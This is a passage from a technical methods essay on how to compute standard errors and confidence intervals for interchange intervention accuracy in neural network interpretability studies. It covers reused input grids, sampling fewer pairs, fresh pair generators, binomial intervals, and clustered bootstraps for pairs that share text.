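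A network that behaves like this is easy to construct. Suppose half of the inputs contain a negation and, independently, half contain a rare noun. Swaps succeed 20% of the time when the base has a negation and the source has a rare noun, and always succeed otherwise. The IIA is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Swaps succeed 60% of the time for bases with a negation and always for other bases, so the variance of the success rate across bases is 0.04. The variance across sources is also 0.04, because sources with a rare noun have the same 60% success rate.

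In a sample of 1,000, the number of inputs with a negation will typically differ from 500 by about 16. An excess of 16 lowers the average over the grid by 0.0063, and so does an excess of 16 rare nouns. Together, these two independent sources of error give 0.0089, almost exactly the standard error above. Running more pairs of the same inputs can't correct an excess of negations, since those inputs are already in the sample.

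The standard error is larger if the same property makes swaps fail in both the base and the source. If swaps fail 80% of the time when both inputs contain a negation, and nouns don't matter, the IIA is still 0.8 and the separate variances are unchanged, but each input now has identical base and source effects, so c = 0.04. The standard error rises to 0.0126, and the million pairs give only as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Whatever the correlation, the two effects together can contribute at most 2p(1 − p)/n to the variance, so a large grid always gives at least the precision of about n/2 independent pairs, here 500.

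At the other extreme, a site can have no input effects, as with an inert site on the MoNLI task. A swap at that site succeeds when the two examples have the same lexical relation. Half of the examples have each relation, so swaps with any given input succeed for exactly half of the others, whether that input is the base or the source. The outcomes vary only through the remainder. For 1,000 sampled examples, the standard error would be 0.0007, close to the 0.0005 for a million independent pairs at an accuracy of 0.5. Vogel and colleagues call such cases "degenerate", which is the standard term.

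A researcher who has run the full grid can estimate the standard error from the results, without guessing the size of the effects. The researcher adds each input's success rate as a base to its success rate as a source. The standard deviation of these 1,000 sums, divided by √1,000, is a good estimate of the standard error unless the effects are close to zero. In the example, the sums have a standard deviation of about 0.28, which again gives a standard error of 0.0089.

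### Running 1% of the pairs

If most of the error comes from the choice of inputs, a researcher can leave out most of the pairs and lose little precision. Blom proposed this in 1976 under the name "incomplete U-statistics". In the simplest version, the researcher draws m pairs at random, with replacement, from the full grid.

The variance of such an estimate has two parts. Let G be the share of successes in the whole grid. Once the 1,000 inputs are fixed, G is a fixed number, and the average of m random pairs varies around it with variance G(1 − G)/m. But G also varies around p, with variance V, because another sample of inputs would give another grid. The expected value of G² is p² + V, so the expected value of G(1 − G) is p(1 − p) − V. Adding the two parts gives

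V + [p(1 − p) − V]/m = (1 − 1/m)V + p(1 − p)/m.

Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2016), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, state the same formula for averages over groups of any size.

In the example, 10,000 random pairs give a variance of 0.00008 + 0.16/10,000 = 0.000096 and a standard error of 0.0098. That is 10% more than the 0.0089 from all one million pairs, with 1% of the swaps. The 2021 study's swaps on BERT took roughly 177 hours of computing time. If the time is proportional to the number of swaps, 10,000 pairs per site would have taken less than two hours.

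Kong and Zheng (2020) explain in *Design based incomplete U-statistics* that, unless the statistic is degenerate, random pairs become as precise as the complete set as the sample grows, provided they far outnumber the inputs. This holds even if their share of all possible pairs shrinks toward zero. Their simulation draws triples from 1,000 observations, which can form 166 million triples. The efficiency, which is the mean squared error of the complete average divided by that of the random-triple average, was 22% with 1,000 random triples and 97% with 57,000.

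The number of pairs matters more when the base and source effects are smaller, so ten pairs per input is not always enough. If these effects had variances of only 0.01 each, the standard error would be 0.0045 for the full grid and 0.0060, a third higher, for 10,000 random pairs.

Random draws also waste some precision because they use some inputs more often than others. A simple alternative is to arrange the 1,000 inputs in a circle in random order and use each as the base for the next ten. This gives 10,000 pairs in which every input is a base ten times and a source ten times. The base and source effects then contribute exactly as they do in the full grid, and only the remainder adds error:

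0.08/1,000 + 0.08/10,000 = 0.000088,

for a standard error of 0.0094. The advantage is larger when there are fewer pairs. With 1,000 pairs, one per base, the circle gives 0.0126 and random draws give 0.0155. According to the formulas of Vogel and colleagues, one can also split 1,000 bases and 1,000 separate sources into 100 groups and run every pair within each group. The standard error is again 0.0094, and this arrangement suits hardware that processes inputs in batches. Kong and Zheng go further and first sort the observations into groups with similar values, then choose combinations of groups according to a balanced plan. In their simulation, 12,000 triples chosen in this way were as precise as all 166 million, while the same number of random triples reached an efficiency of 75%.

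Geiger and colleagues had reason to run the full grid rather than a random 1% of it. Their main score was the size of a clique, and finding cliques requires knowing the outcome in both directions for nearly every pair. A random sample of 10,000 pairs from the grid would include both directions for only about 50 pairs of inputs. The full grid also gives each input 1,000 trials as a base and 1,000 as a source, enough to identify individual sentences on which swaps usually fail. With 10,000 random pairs, each input has about ten trials in each role, too few to tell whether a sentence is difficult or its failures were due to chance. The smaller sample would have been a good substitute only for the maps of average success, and even those would have had fewer pairs with a predicted change.

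### Few inputs or many at the same cost

For a fixed number of swaps, the inputs can come from a small pool or a large one. Clémençon and colleagues illustrate the choice with seven observations and a limit of six pairs. One can pick four observations and use all six pairs they form, or draw six pairs directly from the 21 that all seven form. Both methods take the same amount of computation, but the second usually includes more of the observations.

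With the variances of the worked example and 10,000 swaps, the choice of pool makes a considerable difference:

| How the 10,000 pairs are chosen | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All pairs of 100 inputs | 0.0284 |
| Random pairs from a pool of 1,000 inputs | 0.0098 |
| Random pairs from a pool of 10,000 inputs | 0.0049 |

With the pool of 10,000, the standard error is close to 0.0040, the value for independent pairs. Testing all pairs of 100 inputs is only as informative as testing 220 random pairs from the pool of 1,000. *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (2022) notes more generally that if M evaluations cover all pairs of a subsample, the subsample has only about √M members, so the variance falls in proportion to 1/√M.

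A larger pool requires extra computation that the table leaves out, because the network has to process each source input once before a swap can use the resulting state. For 10,000 swaps from a pool of 10,000 inputs, this adds at most 10,000 runs, so the work at most doubles, while the standard error is about a sixth of that in the first row. There is good reason to reuse a small set so heavily only when suitable inputs are scarce, for example because people have to write them by hand.

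Clémençon and colleagues mainly studied learning, where an algorithm uses the pairs to choose a rule. They prove bounds on how much worse this rule performs than the best one available. Suppose there are n observations and the algorithm can use only about n pairs. If the pairs are drawn at random from the whole dataset, the bound shrinks like √(log n/n), the same rate as with every pair in the dataset. If they are all the pairs of a subsample, the bound shrinks only like √(log n/√n).

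Their experiments show the same pattern. One used 50,000 artificial observations to learn a distance measure that puts items of the same class close together. With 1,225 random pairs, the learned measure came within 5% of the lowest possible error. Taking all pairs from a subsample needed more than 80 observations, or over 3,160 pairs, to do as well. In another experiment, the algorithm chose among ways of dividing 5,000 observations into clusters. The full calculation, which used 25 million terms, selected eight clusters. Five thousand random pairs led to the same choice in all 100 repetitions, while a subsample with the same number of pairs did so in only 57%.

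The variance formula applies directly to interchange interventions, because it concerns the estimate of an average for a fixed site. The learning results are more relevant to choosing a site and to distributed alignment search. Choosing the best of several dozen sites resembles choosing among 20 divisions into clusters, and distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation to make swaps succeed, resembles learning a distance. By the same reasoning, it may be better to train the rotation on pairs from many inputs than on all pairs of a few. But the proofs assume that the algorithm finds the best rule for its training pairs, and gradient descent on a rotation may not, so this extension is plausible but unproven.

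### A claim about 1,000 inputs or about their population

All the standard errors above are for the population from which the inputs came. If the claim concerns only these 1,000 inputs, the full grid has no sampling error, just as the full count of MoNLI had none. The amount of work that is worthwhile therefore depends on the claim. In the worked example, the standard errors are as follows:

| Pairs from the grid of 1,000 inputs | For these 1,000 inputs | For the population |
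|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pairs | 0.0126 | 0.0155 |
| 10,000 random pairs | 0.0040 | 0.0098 |
| 100,000 random pairs | 0.0013 | 0.0090 |
| All 1,000,000 pairs | 0 | 0.0089 |

Testing all one million pairs instead of 10,000 removes the remaining uncertainty about accuracy on these 1,000 inputs, but reduces the standard error for the population by only a tenth. If a paper reports "0.800, from a million pairs", that figure is exact for the sampled inputs, but as an estimate for the population it has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.782 to 0.818.

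The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now recommends that people who test AI systems state which of these two quantities they mean. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, calls performance on a test's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

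The same can happen when we compare two sites. Suppose one scores 0.80 on the full grid and the other 0.79. The first is better on these 1,000 inputs, and no test is needed. Whether we can conclude that it is also better for the population depends on whether the same inputs are difficult for both sites. If the input effects at the two sites are unrelated, the difference of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.013 and could easily be due to chance. If the effects are identical, they cancel when we subtract one score from the other, and the standard error is below 0.001. To estimate the actual standard error, we can first compute the difference between the sites for each input, then apply the method of adding the rates for the two roles.

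MQNLI has a more clearly defined population than MoNLI, which is an advantage here. Its template can generate about 33 trillion different sentences from fixed lists of words, so a random sample of its examples supports a claim about the other examples that the same process would generate and the network would answer correctly. The claim does not extend to words outside those lists. For example, each of the 100 object nouns appears in about ten of the 1,000 premises, but no other object noun appears at all. The standard errors also don't account for differences between networks, because all million swaps at a site used the same trained copy of BERT.

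## Generating a fresh pair for every test: recurrent networks that repeat sequences, 2024

Because the million MQNLI pairs shared only 1,000 inputs, the estimate lost most of its precision. If a program can generate inputs with almost no effort, a researcher can avoid this by building a new base and a new source for every test. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) used inputs of this kind, random strings of symbols, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. When every test has a new pair, textbook formulas for independent trials apply, provided that the claim is about pairs like those the program generates.

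### The repeat task and the pair generator

The network reads a sequence of one to nine symbols from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and must then reproduce the sequence. About 20 trillion such sequences exist. Csordás and colleagues trained their networks on a million of them and tested on 5,000 others. The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and store what they have read in a single vector of 48 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the network. After the marker, the network must reproduce the sequence from this vector alone.

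The simplest algorithm for the task stores the symbol at each position in its own variable. If the network works this way, each position has its own subspace of the vector, and replacing the subspace for position 3 should change only the third symbol. The researchers looked for these subspaces with a variant of distributed alignment search that learns both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to which position.

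The generator builds each pair backwards from the answer:

1. It draws a target sequence at random, say b d a c.
2. It selects each position with probability one half, say positions 1 and 3.
3. It makes the base by putting random symbols at the selected positions, which gives x d y c.
4. It makes the source by putting random symbols at all the other positions, which gives b q a r.

The intervention runs the network on the base and replaces the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from the source. The network should then output b d a c, and the test succeeds only if the whole sequence is right.

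The two rival explanations that scored 5/9 on the three-object task score far lower under this design. If the site has no effect, the network repeats the base, which matches the target at any one position with probability 1/2 + 1/60. A nine-symbol base therefore matches its target at every position only 0.3% of the time. The source matches the target equally often, so a site that carries the whole source sequence gets the same score.

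Short sequences are less informative. With four symbols, the generator selects no position in one case out of 16, so nothing changes and the network only has to repeat the base. The smallest networks repeat 95% of sequences correctly but score 0.00 on the swaps, which suggests that the test contained hardly any pairs where nothing changes.

### Accuracy by size of network

Csordás and colleagues also tested a second algorithm, which stores each pair of neighbouring symbols as a variable. The sequence b d a c contains the pairs bd, da and ac, so changing a middle symbol means replacing two variables. The table gives the average of five training runs.

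| Numbers in the vector | Repeats the sequence correctly | Swaps of single symbols | Swaps of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest networks thus have a separate subspace for each position, and the smallest have neither kind of subspace. The search method probably did not cause the failures, because it found subspaces for neighbouring pairs that scored 0.95 in 64-number networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating. The researchers conclude that the smallest networks store all positions in the same directions and mark each position by magnitude. They based an edit on this idea, adding a scaled difference between two learned symbol vectors, and it changed the symbol correctly 83%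 of the time in the 48-number networks. The edit needs no source input, so the 83% is not an IIA.

The last two columns use different pair distributions. The single-symbol test swaps half of the positions on average, while the neighbouring-pair test changes one symbol at a time. If each single-symbol swap worked 65% of the time, independently of the others, a nine-symbol sequence would come out entirely right in about 18% of tests, which is the score of the 256-number networks. The gap between 0.18 and 0.97 therefore overstates how much better the second algorithm fits, although 65% is still well short of 97%.

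### English words instead of random symbols

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the design to a recurrent network that repeats English words. The network takes phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, as input and was trained on the 30,000 most frequent words. Each test replaces one phoneme, for example turning "plant" into "plint". Before intervening, the researchers checked that the network could repeat both the base and the target.

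Momeni and colleagues build the source by keeping only the new phoneme of the target "plint" and resampling the rest, as in "crisp". They don't use "plint" itself because its state contains the whole answer, so copying all of it would succeed even if the network had no separate subspace for the third phoneme. For subspaces that cover two neighbouring phonemes, the source must also match the target on either side of the change, as in "flinch", but the rest is still resampled.

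Swaps using single-phoneme subspaces scored 0.000 when the target was a made-up word and 0.102 when it was a real one. Two-phoneme subspaces scored 0.173 and 0.227. The researchers conclude that positions do not occupy separate subspaces in this network. Yet when base and target were both real words, the two methods scored 0.568 and 0.704. The network may be biased towards familiar words strongly enough to correct an imperfect swap, in which case the low scores better reflect what the subspaces contain. But the accuracy of single-phoneme swaps depends on whether the words are real or made up, even within one trained network.

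An edit that adds a vector according to the phoneme's position did much better, with an accuracy of 0.723 for made-up targets. Its accuracy also depended on the choice of pairs, rising to 0.866 when the researchers excluded targets with three-phoneme runs that never occur in the training words.

### Independent pairs with related members

The tests are independent even though the base and source of each pair are built around the same target, because the unit of observation is the pair. The generator draws a new length, target, set of positions and set of replacement symbols for each pair. The network and the site stay fixed, so each outcome depends only on these draws, and one pair's outcome carries no information about the next. Similarly, in a survey of randomly chosen married couples, spouses resemble each other, but one couple's answers do not affect another's.

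Two pairs may contain the same short sequence by chance, but this is harmless because the pairs are still drawn independently. In the MQNLI grid, by contrast, every input appeared in 1,999 pairs by design. Word lists are an intermediate case, because pairs built from "plant" and "plants" share most of their text.

Sampling pairs independently makes the estimate precise only for the distribution of pairs that the generator produces. In the single-symbol test, if the replacement symbols are drawn uniformly from all 30, the base and source are related only by their shared length. Drawing two sequences of the same length separately and assembling the target from them would give exactly the same distribution. If the lengths were also drawn independently, they would differ eight times out of nine, and the algorithm makes no prediction when a swap needs a symbol that the source lacks, such as the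 seventh symbol of a three-symbol sequence.

The neighbouring-pair test links the source to the base much more strongly, because the two must match on both sides of the changed symbol. For a symbol in the middle of a sequence, only one in 900 arbitrary sources of the same length meets this condition. If accuracy is 0.97 on matching pairs, accuracy over all pairs of that length could therefore be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.99997, and running more matching pairs cannot narrow this range. The restriction is reasonable, since a source with other neighbours would supply variables that contradict the rest of the sequence, but it should be stated alongside the score.

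Excluding training inputs also changes the distribution. A million random training sequences almost certainly include all 930 sequences of one or two symbols, so none of these can be a test sequence.

### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

If the pairs are independent, the number that give the predicted output follows a binomial distribution. Suppose 97 of 100 fresh pairs do. The usual interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.937 to 1.003, which includes impossible accuracies above 1. This happens because the formula computes the standard error from the observed accuracy, which is itself uncertain.

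Wilson's interval, from 1927, instead contains every accuracy p₀ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one when the standard error is computed from p₀. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, this is (0.9892 ± 0.0386)/1.0384, or 0.915 to 0.990. One can check the lower limit directly. If the true accuracy were 0.9155, the standard error would be 0.0278, and 1.96 times that is exactly the distance to 0.97.

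The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities themselves. If k of the n pairs succeed, its limits L and U are the solutions of

Σ C(n, j) Lʲ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from k to n,

Σ C(n, j) Uʲ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from 0 to k.

L is the accuracy at which 97 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and U is the accuracy at which 97 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from 0.915 to 0.994. U is 1 if every pair succeeds, and L is 0 if every pair fails.

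Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, computed how often each interval contains the true value. The last column of the table gives their average of this rate for each interval, taken over all true accuracies from 0 to 1.

| Method | 97 of 100 succeed | 100 of 100 succeed | Average coverage with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
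| Usual interval | 0.937 to 1.003 | 1 to 1 | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 0.915 to 0.990 | 0.963 to 1 | 95.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.915 to 0.994 | 0.964 to 1 | 96.5% |

Agresti and Coull therefore recommend Wilson's interval for nearly all purposes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern in simulated tests of language models and recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one.

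Wilson's interval is less reliable for near-perfect sites. It contains the true accuracy 95% of the time on average, but Agresti and Coull found that with 100 trials its coverage falls to 83.8% when the true accuracy is 0.998. A single failure in 100 gives an upper limit of 0.9982. A site with a true accuracy of 0.9983 fails at least once in about 16% of such samples, and each time the interval misses the true value. With larger samples, the drop in coverage moves closer to 1 but doesn't disappear. Clopper-Pearson intervals are somewhat wider, but they have at least 95% coverage at every accuracy, so they are the safer choice for a claim that a site is almost perfect. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page for engineers, likewise recommends Wilson's method in general and gives the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method for small numbers of failures.

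Neither interval accounts for differences between trained networks. The 512-number networks averaged 0.91 on single-symbol swaps, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five runs. If each network's score came from 5,000 pairs, its standard error would be 0.004. Improving an estimate for networks of this size in general would therefore require training more networks, since testing more pairs would hardly help. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) makes the same distinction for its Clopper-Pearson intervals, which reflect the sampling of 542 test items but not the randomness of training.

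### The number of pairs for a given margin

Before running a test, one can turn the standard error formula around to find the required sample size. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide for people who test detectors, gives it as

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²,

where d is the desired margin on each side and p is a guess at the accuracy. For a margin of one percentage point, this gives 9,604 pairs if the accuracy is 0.5 and about 3,460 if it is 0.9. Someone with no idea of the accuracy can use 0.5, which requires the most pairs. Halving the margin requires four times as many. The size of the pair space still makes no difference, so 9,604 pairs are enough even for the 4 × 10²⁶ or so that sequences of nine symbols can form.

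The pair space does matter when it is a fixed list that is not much larger than the sample. A researcher who draws n of N listed pairs without replacement has already seen part of what the estimate is about, so the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction:

√(p(1 − p)/n) · √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

If n₀ is the number of pairs from the earlier formula, the number needed is n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). The three-object task has N = 6,561 pairs, so the number needed there is much smaller than n₀.

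| Expected accuracy | Pairs for a margin of 0.01, very large pair space | Pairs for the same margin, list of 6,561 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,604 | 3,899 |
| 0.90 | 3,458 | 2,265 |
| 0.97 | 1,118 | 956 |

With ten objects and 100 million pairs, the correction reduces the required sample of 9,604 pairs by less than one. It applies only to claims about the list itself, so claims about new inputs still require the variance formulas for reused inputs.

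### No failures in 1,000 pairs

Suppose now that all 1,000 fresh pairs succeed, so that the usual interval shrinks to a single point. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making this result surprising. If the true failure rate is f, all n pairs succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

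With no failures in 1,000 pairs, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 0.299%, so the accuracy is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives an upper bound of 0.37% because it puts 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%. Lowering the one-sided bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 pairs would raise the one-sided bound to about 0.47%.

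The calculation requires the exact number of failures, because a published accuracy of 1.00, rounded to two decimals, could include as many as 25 failures in 5,000 pairs. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.7%, compared with 0.06% if there were no failures.

The bound applies to the average failure rate under the distribution the pairs were sampled from. If no pair is more than r times as common under another distribution, the failure rate there is at most r times the bound. For example, a generator that draws all nine lengths equally often produces nine-symbol pairs a ninth of the time, but these pairs make up 99.9% of all same-length pairs. Sampling uniformly from all same-length pairs would therefore make each nine-symbol pair about nine times as common, and the 0.3% bound would become 2.7%.

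A perfect score on a sample does not show that every pair succeeds. Among the 4 × 10²⁶ nine-symbol pairs, a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean about 10²⁴ failing pairs. The failures could also be systematic. Suppose the swap fails only when base and source both begin with the symbol b, and always fails then. This is true of one pair in 900, so a sample of 1,000 has a 33% chance of containing no such pair, in which case the test would not detect this simple, predictable departure from the algorithm.

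Testing more pairs lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. On a fixed list, drawing without replacement takes fewer draws, but there is still little reason to sample. If one of the 6,561 three-object pairs fails, a 95% chance of finding it takes 6,233 draws without replacement, compared with nearly 20,000 with replacement. Testing the remaining 328 pairs would show for certain whether any pair fails.

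## Confidence intervals when pairs share text: two studies of late 2026

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are valid when every test uses a fresh pair. Researchers who study language models usually have a limited stock of sentences, so they test each pair in both directions or build many sentences from the same few nouns. The outcomes are then dependent, and an interval that ignores this is usually too narrow. Two studies from late 2026 account for the dependence by resampling whole groups of related pairs, which works as long as the groups don't overlap. The groups do overlap when each base is paired with many sources and each source with many bases. Better methods for that case come from research on film ratings and on conflicts between countries.

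### Resampling each pair with its mirror

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, from November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how far a swap moves a language model's preference from the base's answer to the source's. They cover 90 tasks and 14 models, and many of their test sets contain 100 pairs, made up of 50 pairs and their mirrors. A mirror uses the same two sentences as the original pair, so one odd sentence can affect both swaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore treat a pair and its mirror as one cluster. They compute intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets:

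1. Put each pair into a cluster with the pairs it depends on, here only its mirror.
2. From the 50 clusters, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the results of all pairs in these clusters, counting a cluster twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Tanyel and Ayvaz use 2,000 repetitions.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

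They keep a combination of task and model only if it has at least 20 clusters, which excluded 14 combinations with 10 to 18. They count a result as above some value only if its whole 95% interval lies above that value. If the true result exactly equals the value, they will still count it as above about 2.5% of the time. With 1,168 combinations, a few such errors are likely, so Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their main count with a correction for multiple tests, which lowered it only from 1,096 to 1,093. An interval that includes the value is not evidence that the result equals it, since an interval from 20 clusters may be wide enough to include almost any value of interest.

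### A worked example with 50 mirrored pairs

These intervals are mainly for effect sizes, but the same steps give an interval for IIA if each pair is scored 1 when the output matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. Suppose both swaps succeed in 38 of the 50 clusters, exactly one succeeds in 4, and neither succeeds in 8. IIA is then (76 + 4)/100 = 0.80, and the formula for independent pairs gives a standard error of 0.040.

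The cluster averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, so their variance is

(38 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.8²)/50 = 0.14.

The standard error of an average over 50 clusters is then √(0.14/50) = 0.053, and the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90 instead of from 0.72 to 0.88. The bootstrap gives nearly the same interval, about 0.69 to 0.90.

Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two variances the design effect. If m outcomes each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average has variance (v/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] instead of v/m. The design effect for clusters of m pairs is therefore

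1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is 2 and ρ is 0.75, so the design effect is 1.75 and the 100 pairs are equivalent to 100/1.75 ≈ 57 independent ones. If mirrors always had the same outcome, the 100 pairs would be equivalent to 50. Wilson's formula can also be used with 57 in place of 100, which gives an interval of 0.68 to 0.88.

A researcher has to estimate ρ for the right-or-wrong outcomes themselves. The effect sizes of a pair and its mirror may be closely related even when both are large enough to change the answer every time, and then accuracy doesn't vary.

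The correlation can also be negative. At one site in a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a direction that moved the model's judgment of a film review strongly towards "terrible" but hardly at all towards "great". If swaps at such a site always succeeded one way and failed the other, every cluster would average 0.5 and the cluster bootstrap would give a standard error of zero. That standard error is correct, since any other mirrored test set would also score 0.5, but accuracy should be reported for each direction of swap because the overall score hides the asymmetry.

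### Blocks of sentences that share nouns

Pairs can share text without being mirrors of each other. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, an October 2026 study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues test whether a model continues a sentence with "is" or "are". The base might begin with a schoolgirl near an iceberg, and the source with several schoolgirls near the same iceberg. The intervention uses features from a sparse autoencoder to shift part of the base's state towards the source's. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state as a combination of many learned directions. The study compares how several ways of calculating how strongly each feature is present affect the model's preference between the two verbs.

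For the main test, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Zhang and colleagues divided their nouns into blocks of two subjects and two distracting nouns, with no noun in more than one block. Combining these with four prepositions, and making the distracting noun singular or plural, gives 32 sentence pairs per block. If the model handles one noun poorly, this affects many pairs in that noun's block but none in other blocks, so the block is a natural cluster.

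The 62 blocks produced 1,984 sentence pairs, of which 252 passed all the checks. One of the checks was that the model answer both sentences correctly without any intervention. Testing these pairs in both directions gave 504 swaps. The comparison required the two interventions to have equal strength, and the researchers could achieve this in 478 swaps, from 49 blocks.

Some of the 49 blocks contributed many more swaps than others, so their number overstates the independent information. Zhang and colleagues also report an effective number of blocks,

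1/Σ w²,

where w is a block's share of the total weight in the average. For 49 equal blocks this would be 49, but here it is about 31.

The effective number of clusters also extends the design effect to clusters of unequal size. If every swap has equal weight, m becomes the number of swaps divided by the effective number of clusters, roughly 478/31 ≈ 15 here, compared with a plain average cluster size of 478/49 ≈ 10. (Zhang and colleagues weight four grammatical cases equally, which makes little difference because the cases are of similar size.) The 478 swaps would give as much precision as about 196 independent ones if the correlation within blocks were only 0.1, and as much as 31 if it were perfect.

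For most of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues draw whole blocks 10,000 times, keeping both directions of each pair together. For the 49 blocks they use a formula instead. Within each block, one adds up the deviations of its swaps from the overall average and divides by the total number of swaps. If u is the result for a block and B is the number of blocks, the standard error is

√(B/(B − 1) · Σ u²).

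This is the version for a plain average, and it gives 0.0535 in the mirrored example. Zhang and colleagues then multiply the result by a value from Student's t distribution, which is larger than 1.96 when there are few blocks. Their main estimate was that the gap between two interventions shrank by 0.72 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next words). The interval ran from 0.32 to 1.12, so the margin was 0.40, wider than the 0.25 they had planned.

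Their original plan was closer to an IIA study. They intended to measure how often the source's answer outranks the base's after a swap, which is IIA on impactful pairs if only those two answers count. They calculated that the 252 remaining sentence pairs would give a margin of 0.1053, above their limit of 0.10, so they stopped before measuring any effects. For comparison, 504 independent swaps would have given a margin of at most 0.044 for a single rate.

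Blocks account for shared nouns but not for shared sentence patterns. Zhang and colleagues warn that templates or related meanings could make blocks dependent on one another, which would invalidate the intervals. Since all the sentences follow one pattern, the intervals are best read as describing results for other nouns in that pattern.

### Many bases and many sources

A noun block is self-contained, but sentences often recur across clusters. In six of Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment tasks, the test pairs reuse only 10 to 21 sentences. As a check, they put pairs that share a base or a source sentence in the same cluster. None of their main results changed from "above" to "not above", but 139 of the 1,168 combinations fell below the minimum of 20 clusters, including all six of these tasks. This approach fails completely if every base is paired with every source, because any two pairs are then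 linked through a third that shares the base of one and the source of the other, and the whole grid becomes a single cluster.

Clustering by base alone avoids this but ignores the sources. Suppose 20 bases meet 20 different sources in all 400 combinations, with the variances used earlier for the MQNLI grid: 0.04 for base effects, 0.04 for source effects and 0.08 for the remainder. The true standard error is

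√(0.04/20 + 0.04/20 + 0.08/400) = 0.065.

A bootstrap that draws only bases uses the same 20 sources in all 2,000 repetitions. Its standard error, about 0.046, therefore does not account for the possibility that those sources happen to be easy and 20 others might be harder.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies the same structure in film ratings, where each customer rates many films and each film has many raters. The solution is to resample bases and sources independently, each with replacement, and keep every tested pair whose base and source were both drawn. If a base is drawn twice and a source three times, their pair counts six times. If the researcher tested only some combinations, the number of pairs varies between resamples, so each average has to be calculated using the number of pairs in that resample, counting repeats. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with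 Random Effects* (2018) uses the method for experiments in which many people respond to the same words.

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such data, even for the plain average of a complete table. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. For large tables with many gaps, Owen calculates that it overstates the variance by about twice the variance for independent pairs. This matters little if each input occurs in many pairs and the remainder isn't the main source of variation. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate as the numbers of both kinds of cluster grow.

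A formula from econometrics gives a similar answer without resampling. It computes the variance with pairs clustered by base, adds the variance with pairs clustered by source, and subtracts the variance with each combination as its own cluster, which the other two both include. The results for the 20-by-20 grid are as follows:

| Method | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat the 400 pairs as independent | 0.020 |
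| Resample bases only | 0.046 |
| Two-way formula | 0.063 |
| Resample bases and sources separately | 0.066 |
| True value | 0.065 |

Tanyel and Ayvaz use the two-way formula for tasks from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, because the same entity occurs in many of the pairs. In one task, each pair joins a city in Asia to a city in Europe, and either can be the base. They cluster by the Asian city and by the European city instead of by base and source. This keeps all the pairs that involve a given city in the same cluster, whether the city is the base or the source. They also keep the total at or above the larger of the two one-way variances, since the subtraction can make it too small.

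### Inputs that are both base and source

If any input can pair with any other in either role, as in the MQNLI grid, the bases and sources are not two separate groups to resample. Suppose one pair has input 3 as its base and input 7 as its source, and another has input 7 as its base and input 12 as its source. Both pairs contain input 7, but both two-way methods treat them as unrelated because they have different bases and different sources.

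Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, solve this problem for data on pairs of countries. A change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others, so they treat two pairs as dependent whenever they have a member in common. For the average over n pairs, leaving out pairs of an input with itself, their variance estimate reduces to

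(Σ Sᵢ² − Σ Tᵢⱼ²)/n².

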